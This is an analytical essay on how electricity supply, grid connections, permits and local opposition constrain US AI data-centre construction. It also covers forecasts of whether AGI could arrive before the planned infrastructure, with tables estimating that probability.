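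The queue for grid connections is slow partly because joining it has been almost free. Developers request connections before they have customers, or request them in several places for the same project, and applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, the grid operator has to repeat the studies of projects behind it, and may remove from its plan the upgrades that project was going to pay for. Longer waits encourage more speculative requests. Operators have raised deposits and begun to study projects in groups, but the backlog has kept growing.

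Texas avoids some of the delay. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, lets a power plant connect before the upgrades are finished if it agrees to cut its output when the lines are full. Other American grids offer something similar, but developers have requested the slower, guaranteed connection for 87% of the capacity in those grids' queues. A plant without a guaranteed connection doesn't get the payments those grids make to generators for being available at peak times.

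Even if the queues improved, the country would still have too few power lines. Allianz estimates that projected demand requires about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, ten times the current pace. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities "got out of practice" after 25 years of little growth in demand.

### Ways round the grid

Most companies that avoid the grid burn gas on site. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI data centres that will generate their own power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But it expects only about 3 GW of American computing equipment to run this way by the end of 2026, so on-site power is still mostly untested at large scale.

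Cost is a minor obstacle. A power plant for a site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion, compared with roughly $44 billion for the data centre, so doubling the plant's cost would add around a tenth to the total. Holbrook and colleagues say a developer can earn back the cost of the plant in 20 days, since selling a model's answers can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt at a 90% margin. This estimate counts all this income towards the power plant, although it also has to pay for the chips, and assumes that prices won't fall as everyone adds capacity. Still, it explains why companies will pay a large premium to start a year earlier.

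Equipment is harder to get. Utilities want the same large turbines, and manufacturers are sold out until after 2030. One buyer took over another's place in the queue for 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Many data centres now use piston engines instead, which are in less demand from utilities. INNIO, one of the main engine manufacturers, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Over the past year, the number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22.

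Air permits favour small plants. Suppose a gas plant emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Running 250 MW all year would emit

0.10 × 250,000 × 8,760 = 219 million grams,

or 241 US tons. The plant would reach the 250-ton threshold at about 259 MW, and a 1 GW plant would emit almost four times the limit. Developers can accept a cap on operating hours, build in phases or choose cleaner equipment. Texas approved one 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee, although a permit of that kind doesn't mean that the project has a customer, money or gas.

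A site without a grid connection also has to keep its own power stable. At xAI's first Colossus cluster, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second as the chips worked, which can wear out a generator's shaft. The company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. Batteries are less useful as a main supply because most run down within a few hours. Solar panels and batteries would avoid the need for an air permit and a pipeline, but they produce too little current during a short circuit to trip ordinary circuit breakers reliably. An off-grid site that relies on them needs extra equipment to provide the surge that generators driven by engines or turbines produce naturally.

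Using the grid less at peak times may be cheaper for data centres than avoiding it. Engineers size a grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI overview, estimates that data centres could free 76 GW by partially shutting down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44. At SemiAnalysis' figure of $100 billion a year, the cut would cost a one-gigawatt site about $250 million in revenue, far less than a year's delay.

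Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The 76 GW is also a national total, and the line serving a particular site may be full for much of the year. Some data centres may have little choice, though. Gramlich expects utilities to offer provisional connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained.

A developer can also take over the output of an existing power station, which avoids the wait for new generators. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. Such arrangements leave less electricity for everyone else on the grid, so the regulators required the data centre to cut its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant to return its full output to the grid, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT.

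### Announced, under construction and in use

Developers have announced several times as much data centre capacity as exists. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) cites the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie, who counted 241 GW of American data centre projects at the end of 2025 but found only a third of the projects in active development. An undated Data Center Post article reports 40 GW in operation and 24 GW under construction.

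| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Planned, end of 2025 | 241 GW |
| In active development, end of 2025 | About 80 GW, if those projects are of average size |
| Under construction, undated | 24 GW |
| In operation, all US data centres, undated | 40 GW |
| In operation, Epoch AI's 99 tracked AI sites (some abroad), November 2026 | 20.4 GW |

Most of the planned data-center capacity will probably never be built. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* reported in October 2026 that connection requests in Texas were more than five times the state's electricity supply, partly because some applicants are considering several sites. Uptime Institute's forecast implies that 25% of announced capacity will be built, which is lower than the 35% estimate.

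Actual consumption is lower than capacity. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton compares the three estimates he considers most reliable. American data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 20 GW. For 2030, the International Energy Agency expects 426 terawatt-hours (49 GW), and the Electric Power Research Institute gives a range of 383 to 793 terawatt-hours (44 to 91 GW). Ostrovsky estimates that AI alone could need up to 100 GW in 2030 if the current trend continues. Egan, of the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, cites a Grid Strategies report that growth in data centres is unlikely to need much more than 65 GW through 2030.

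If they are built, planned power plants could meet the demand in most of these forecasts. Allianz considers the planned additions sufficient, though data centres may take nearly half of them. But Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that builders haven't started on about 86% of the planned American gas capacity. Worldwide, two-thirds of the gas capacity in development has no named turbine or engine manufacturer. Data centres also compete for new power with electric vehicles, heating and factories, to which Gramlich attributes about half of the growth in demand.

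Reports of failed projects also call for caution. Allianz states that developers delayed or cancelled half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace this widely repeated claim to an April Bloomberg article about electrical parts and say that other outlets then restated it more strongly. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that builders are starting more projects despite delays and cancellations. Tenants are still taking nearly all the space on offer. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main American markets in the first half of 2026.

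### What the federal government can speed up

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres. *The Real AI Bottleneck*, a personal newsletter, points out that the worst delays come from grid queues and local land-use disputes, which an executive order mostly can't change. In the same month, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Building there avoids land purchases and some local politics, but each site still needs a grid connection or its own generators.

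The department can also use emergency powers when the grid is short of electricity. According to Allianz, it used them in early 2026 to move data centres onto backup generators during peak demand. This helps a region through a few difficult hours but adds no permanent supply.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the main electricity networks, has more influence over connection times. In June 2026 it found that the major grid operators' rules for large users appeared inadequate (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). David LaCerte of FERC said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own. FERC still did less than the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

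FERC has also blocked one attempt to manage demand. PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago, wanted the right to cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

In November PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If that review replaced the median 34 months that power plants needed to reach an agreement in 2023, the median wait would fall from 55 months to about 33. This estimate is rough because the two medians cover different groups of plants and PJM's queue has been the slowest. Even if PJM adopts the change, a plant whose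 developer applied in early 2027 would connect in late 2029.

States can also delay data centres. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that had applied for a grid connection, which temporarily stopped new connections. Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* attributes the order mainly to his re-election campaign and expects little harm beyond the delay. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, is due to file its final report in mid-December 2026.

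### Local votes and the 191 GW at risk

Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (2026) reported that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Opposition had been growing all year. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties distancing themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted.

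Electricity bills are one of the main complaints, and the evidence on them is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study in which states with growing demand tended to have lower average prices, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. Allianz finds that data centres have raised prices by only 0.6% on average, but that they caused about 7.8 percentage points of a 24.5% rise at the most exposed utilities between 2020 and 2024. Arshad reports a Cornell University study of four grids in which data centres paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs from their growth in 2025. Residents near a large cluster therefore have more reason to worry about their bills than the national average suggests.

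Developers were already abandoning more projects before the vote. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would have paid for about 1.5 GW of working data centres, which is small compared with the capacity under construction. If the $64 billion excludes chips, as figures announced by property developers often do, the halted capacity would be larger.

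The energy analysts Orennia estimate that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about four-fifths of the capacity of all the projects Wood Mackenzie counted a year earlier. But some projects at risk may still go ahead, and many would have failed anyway. If developers would otherwise have built 35% of the 191 GW, about 67 GW is at stake, which is still more than three times the current capacity of the sites Epoch AI tracks.

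So far, local bans have mostly moved construction elsewhere. Fierce Network's *Data centers become ‘sleeper issue’ that could decide elections* quotes an analyst saying Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have fallen down the rankings because of local constraints, while capacity in Texas grew 71% in a year. Orennia's estimate is worrying for developers because Texas is one of the states at risk. Developers can easily avoid a few hostile counties, but a statewide limit in Texas would remove the place where they have found it easiest to build.

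### Whether power will stop growth before 2030

Some analysts expect the grid to stop or nearly stop the expansion this decade. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Its analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel told Munis that utilities can't build fast enough for such large users. ERCOT forecasts a power shortage in summer 2028, and in 2025 PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet the demand it had projected.

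*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky thinks the country will "probably" increase supply fast enough. American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and real prices barely moved, so the lack of growth is weak evidence of how much the industry could build for customers willing to pay. AI companies spend far more on chips than on energy, so they can afford expensive electricity. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise predicts that power constraints will raise costs and change where companies build, but probably won't stop them from scaling up this decade.

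However, developers can't get turbines faster than factories can make them, whatever they pay. If half of the 75 GW on order is running by 2030 and the grid supplies nothing new, new on-site capacity would be 37.5 GW, but some of that would be spare. Project Jupiter, for instance, plans 2.45 GW of generation for 1.3 GW of IT power, which needs about 1.7 GW including cooling at the usual ratio. Scaling the 37.5 GW down by the same proportion leaves about 26 GW. Adding the 20.4 GW at Epoch AI's tracked sites gives a rough total of 46 GW.

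The power available to AI data centres would then a little more than double in four years, a sharp slowdown from its recent pace of doubling about every year. The grid will surely add something, and flexible demand could add much more, so 46 GW is pessimistic unless most of the orders fail. Reaching 100 GW by 2030 would require the grid, on-site generation and flexible demand all to go well. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for American AI power in 2030 was far too low, which also favours its side of the argument.

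A single training run may be harder to power than the industry as a whole. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so developers would have to link several sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10 GW run might be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they try this.

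### China and smaller countries

By Epoch AI's figures, 5% of the electricity China generated in 2024 would support 60 GW of AI, compared with 30 GW in the United States. At the same share, Britain could supply 1.7 GW, enough for one site somewhat larger than Stargate Abilene, and France 3 GW, enough for two such sites. Japan's 6 GW could in principle power a 5 GW training run, but would leave only 1 GW for running the finished model. These countries could build more power stations or give AI a larger share, but their governments would then have to justify doing so to the households and factories on the same grid.

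China is also adding supply much faster. An analyst quoted in Delaware Valley Journal puts the capacity connected in 2024 at 429 GW, about ten times the American total. Wind and solar made up 83% of this and produce well below their rated capacity on average, so the real advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. But the 54 GW of new coal and gas plants alone could power more than twice the AI capacity now at Epoch AI's 99 sites. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI centres in 2025, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

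Extra electricity for AI is useful only if a country has chips to run on it. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, treats the number of chips a country can run as the smaller of the number it can power and the number it has. According to the paper, export controls leave China short of advanced chips, while the United States is short of power. China could build the power supply for a 5 GW site sooner than an American company could, but still have too few chips to fill it.

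## How far capabilities depend on new data centres

A shortage of power, chips or public consent that holds up new data centres may also delay AGI, in which case a country would lose little by building slowly. But if developers can reach AGI on the chips they already have, every year of delay in building leaves the country further behind. Which is closer to the truth depends on what developers need the extra chips for.

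### Training, experiments and inference

An AI developer uses some of its chips for the final training run that produces a model for release. It uses others for experiments, including training trial models that it never releases. The rest run inference for customers and, increasingly, for the company's own researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. A company whose new data centre was late could therefore make its final run five times larger by assigning half of its research chips to the run. That increase equals about a year of growth at the recent pace, but the company could do this only once, the chips would have to be well connected, and it would lose nearly half of its experiments.

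Experiments also compete with inference for chips, so running more AI researchers on the same hardware leaves less of it for testing their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A forecast of the delay

In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would manage long tasks if compute grew more slowly. They begin with two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient is worth twice as many chips. The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

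improvement per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency already reached and E is the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only chips limit research, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI improving itself through software alone.

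If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms soon improve at a steady rate too, λ/β times as fast. When training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The term s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If s, λ and β are all constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 14 months.

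To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. They found that s was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the highest levels. Data from two families is weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

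The projection of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, reported by The Information, and on the assumption that compute per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
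| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone that is two doublings away at that point comes 14 months late, and one that is eight doublings away comes almost five years late.

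The delays grow if the levelling off is real. With a curve that allows for it, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two. Adding researchers to the second equation makes less difference. With them included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

However, that last figure assumes that research labour grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year, and AI that does research makes labour grow much faster. In the same formula, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year as time horizons did, labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel out the halving. Cotra thinks AI has already multiplied research labour at Anthropic by about ten, so growth on that scale is conceivable for a year or two.

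### What has happened to time horizons since

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that time horizons were doubling every four months by October 2026. The formula could explain this only if compute were growing about eightfold a year. OpenAI's capacity grew only roughly fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration either. At least for now, time horizons are no longer growing in simple proportion to compute.

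Compute could still explain more of the acceleration than these totals suggest. 80,000 Hours points out that reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to the majority now. Developers expanded a very productive kind of training much faster than their total compute, and they can't repeat this. If this expansion caused most of the acceleration, growth in time horizons should soon slow, but it may not if AI researchers were the cause.

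The measurements are rough. Even after METR (2026) revised its method in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the others.

Even so, the faster pace changes which milestones a slowdown could delay. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the record task length at about five hours in early 2026, at 50% success. Reaching a working month, or about 170 hours, would take about five more doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI reaches that milestone in early 2029, which matches the date that Whitfill and colleagues give without a slowdown. If each takes four months, AI reaches it in late 2027. OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow from about 2028, which would be too late to delay the milestone at that faster pace.

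### Better software on the same chips

Some researchers think AI could keep improving quickly even if nobody built another data centre. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and those systems could then find even better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast this process could run once AI does all the research. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

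The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If r is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below one, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend below one. Using average values from the same source, they find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months.

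In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

The main objection to the calculation by Chan and colleagues is that it leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Nobody can know whether a new training method works without testing it, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

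### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function. In the version below, compute and labour both start at 1 and matter equally:

speed of software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour rises to 100. If ρ is −1, substitution is hard, and the speed is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98. If ρ is 0.5, substitution is easy, and the speed is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

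| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| As in US manufacturing (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Somewhat hard (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Cotra's square-root rule (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| Easy (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

If ρ is negative, no amount of labour can push progress past a certain speed. Epoch AI has used the manufacturing figure to argue that software improvement on fixed chips would fizzle out early.

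Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He objects that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. He adds that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a small survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

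Davidson also thinks the ceilings in the top two rows are implausibly low. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn from smaller ones and optimise every piece of code, and only one of these approaches would have to work to exceed those ceilings. It is also easier for factories to replace one input with another when they have years to reorganise, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

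He also replies that researchers need chips only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so researchers could run more experiments even with no new data centres.

### Whether experiments must keep getting bigger

The strongest objection to Davidson is that experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones. If a useful experiment must use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run, better algorithms wouldn't let a company run more of them, because they make the experiment and the training run more powerful in the same proportion. The company's chips would still limit how many it could run.

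Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This suggests that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other, with an elasticity of 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than pay, and the companies didn't replace those experiments with researchers. Measured this way, the elasticity is about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments. That is worse than the top row of the table.

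The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but figures this far apart make it hard to believe that anyone knows whether it was.

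Davidson replies that experiments near the size of the largest training runs aren't essential to improving algorithms. Over the past decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near that size were possible. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

This is a good reply to the claim that experiments must always keep pace with the largest models, but a weaker one to the worry that some software progress happens only because compute is growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

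They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling algorithm quality changes nothing until compute also doubles, which raises capability to 40,000. But they add that developers may have found methods of this kind because they expected more chips, and would look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

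Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In the table, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress six to ten times as fast anywhere in that range, which is why he thinks a bottleneck would matter mainly in the later stages. He still gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a formal model, leaves the question to future research.

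Recent progress at Anthropic makes the hardest case, in the top row, unlikely. Cotra estimates that AI has made the company's methods improve two to three times as fast, and in that row the pace can at most double. But her estimate is little help in choosing between the middle rows, which differ by less than a third when labour grows tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop would sustain itself, with no further growth in compute or staff, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models rose 16 points, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. But 9% is an average, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the whole gain had come in the last nine points, it would have been about 15%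 per point. The researchers also believe the effect is growing, so the loop could cross the threshold without any new data centres, though a bottleneck could later push it back below.

### Why the chance of AGI may peak around 2030

If the loop doesn't become self-sustaining, AI progress will depend on investment that can't keep growing at its present rate. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. The chance of AGI arriving in any given year would then peak around the end of the decade.

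*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending. The compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, but compute per dollar was growing only about 1.4-fold. The rest came from spending 2.35 times as much each year. At that rate, one training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until 2050.

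A simple example shows how this affects the yearly chance of AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), divides recent growth in "effective compute" into three factors: each year, hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so suppose that every tenfold increase brings a 5% chance of reaching AGI.

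| What happens | Growth in effective compute per year | Chance of AGI per year |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 11-fold | 5.3% |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 3.3% |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 2.1-fold | 1.6% |

The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. The 5% is arbitrary, but the proportions don't depend on it. A stall in spending would cut the yearly chance by two-fifths to two-thirds, depending on how much algorithmic progress depends on new chips.

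A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected progress to slow visibly two or three years after growth in compute did, because developers take time to make full use of large new systems. If spending levels off in 2029, the yearly chance of AGI might therefore stay high until 2031 or 2032.

Forecasters do not agree that the yearly chance of AGI arriving will peak in 2030. Metaculus gives a 25% chance that it arrives in the 17 months before March 2028, 25% for the following 32 months, and 25% for the six years after that, so its yearly chance is highest now. The expert panel's yearly chance is nearly flat until the 2060s. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected growth in compute to start slowing in about four years. He gave a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of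 2033, so his average yearly chance is higher in those four years than before 2029.

Spending may also last longer than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that present trends could feasibly continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the main risks. AI companies' revenue has already passed $100 billion a year, and AI that greatly increased economic output could pay for another round of growth. But AI this useful might well count as AGI under the looser definitions.

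If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, infrastructure will have time to catch up. A chip factory that takes five years to build or a grid connection that takes seven is far too slow for AGI in 2027, but quick enough if the chance of AGI arriving in any given year has fallen to 1% or 2%. The absence of AGI by then would also be evidence that it needs more compute than people thought or a different method, and either would push the expected date back further. Construction delays before 2030 could themselves make AGI arrive later, because they would spread the present growth in compute over more years, lowering the chance of AGI this decade and raising it in the next.

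### Enough chips to train, too few to run

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run at once. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Even the low figure is hundreds of times larger than any AI company's research staff, so a delay in building data centres wouldn't stop a developer from automating its own research.

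The estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. If each one needed 100 times as much, because the model was larger or reasoned for longer, OpenAI could run 200,000 of them. That would still transform AI research but would cover little of the country's office work. Genewein and colleagues warn that advanced models may need much more compute. In cyber-defence, cheaper AI could lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. Developers may also keep a large share of their chips for research.

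A shortage like this could delay AGI under the expert panel's price-capped definition, but the shortage would shrink quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms should cut the cost of the compute needed for a fixed task by a factor of at least four each year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a developer that could meet only 1% of demand would catch up in a little over three years, if demand stayed the same and the developer replaced its old chips with new ones. If spending on chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about two years.

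In this example, a stalled build-out delays widespread use of AGI by more than a year without delaying its development. During that time, the developer and its best-paying customers would have a technology that most of the country could not yet afford to use.

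## Calculating the probability that capability comes first

To find the chance that AGI comes before the infrastructure is ready, take each year in turn, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that the infrastructure is still unready, and add up the results:

P(capability first) = sum over all years of P(AGI arrives in the year) × P(infrastructure is unready at the end of the year)

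Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the two dates are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change your estimate of the other. They probably aren't, but assuming independence is the simplest place to start.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this probability. The closest calculation is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the steps they considered necessary for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their method can't be reused here because it treats whatever AGI needs as a condition for AGI, while the question here is whether AGI could arrive without the planned infrastructure. The figures below are therefore an illustration. The AGI dates come from published forecasts, but the construction probabilities are assumptions.

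### Three forecasts and one threshold

This calculation assumes that the infrastructure is ready once the United States has 50 GW of AI data centres, and a single site of 5 GW that can be used for training. Anthropic said in 2025 that the country would need about this much by 2028. The calculation also assumes that the chance of being ready is 5% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2032, and 100% after that. The 30% may be too high, because the largest site that Epoch AI expects by the middle of 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have only about 3.2 GW of facility power.

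None of the three AGI forecasts gives a chance for every year, so the gaps have to be filled in:

- The expert panel's forecast, converted to an unconditional one, gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Spread evenly over 13 years, that is about 1.5% a year.
- Metaculus gave 25% by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. The table spreads each quarter evenly between its dates, with the first quarter starting in January 2027.
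- Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The table uses the midpoint, 50%. For later years it assumes a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives in the year if it hasn't already.

| Year | Chance of being unready at year's end | AGI arrives: expert panel | AGI arrives: Metaculus | AGI arrives: AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
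| 2027 | 95% | 1.5% | 20.3% | 50% |
| 2028 | 70% | 1.5% | 12.1% | 10% |
| 2029 | 45% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 8% |
| 2030 | 25% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| 2031 | 12% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 2032 | 5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| **Capability first** | | **4%** | **35%** | **61%** |

For example, the year 2028 adds 12.1% × 70% = 8.4 percentage points to the Metaculus total. The year 2027 alone accounts for more than half of that total and more than three-quarters of the AI Futures Project's. Both results therefore depend mainly on whether AGI could arrive within about a year.

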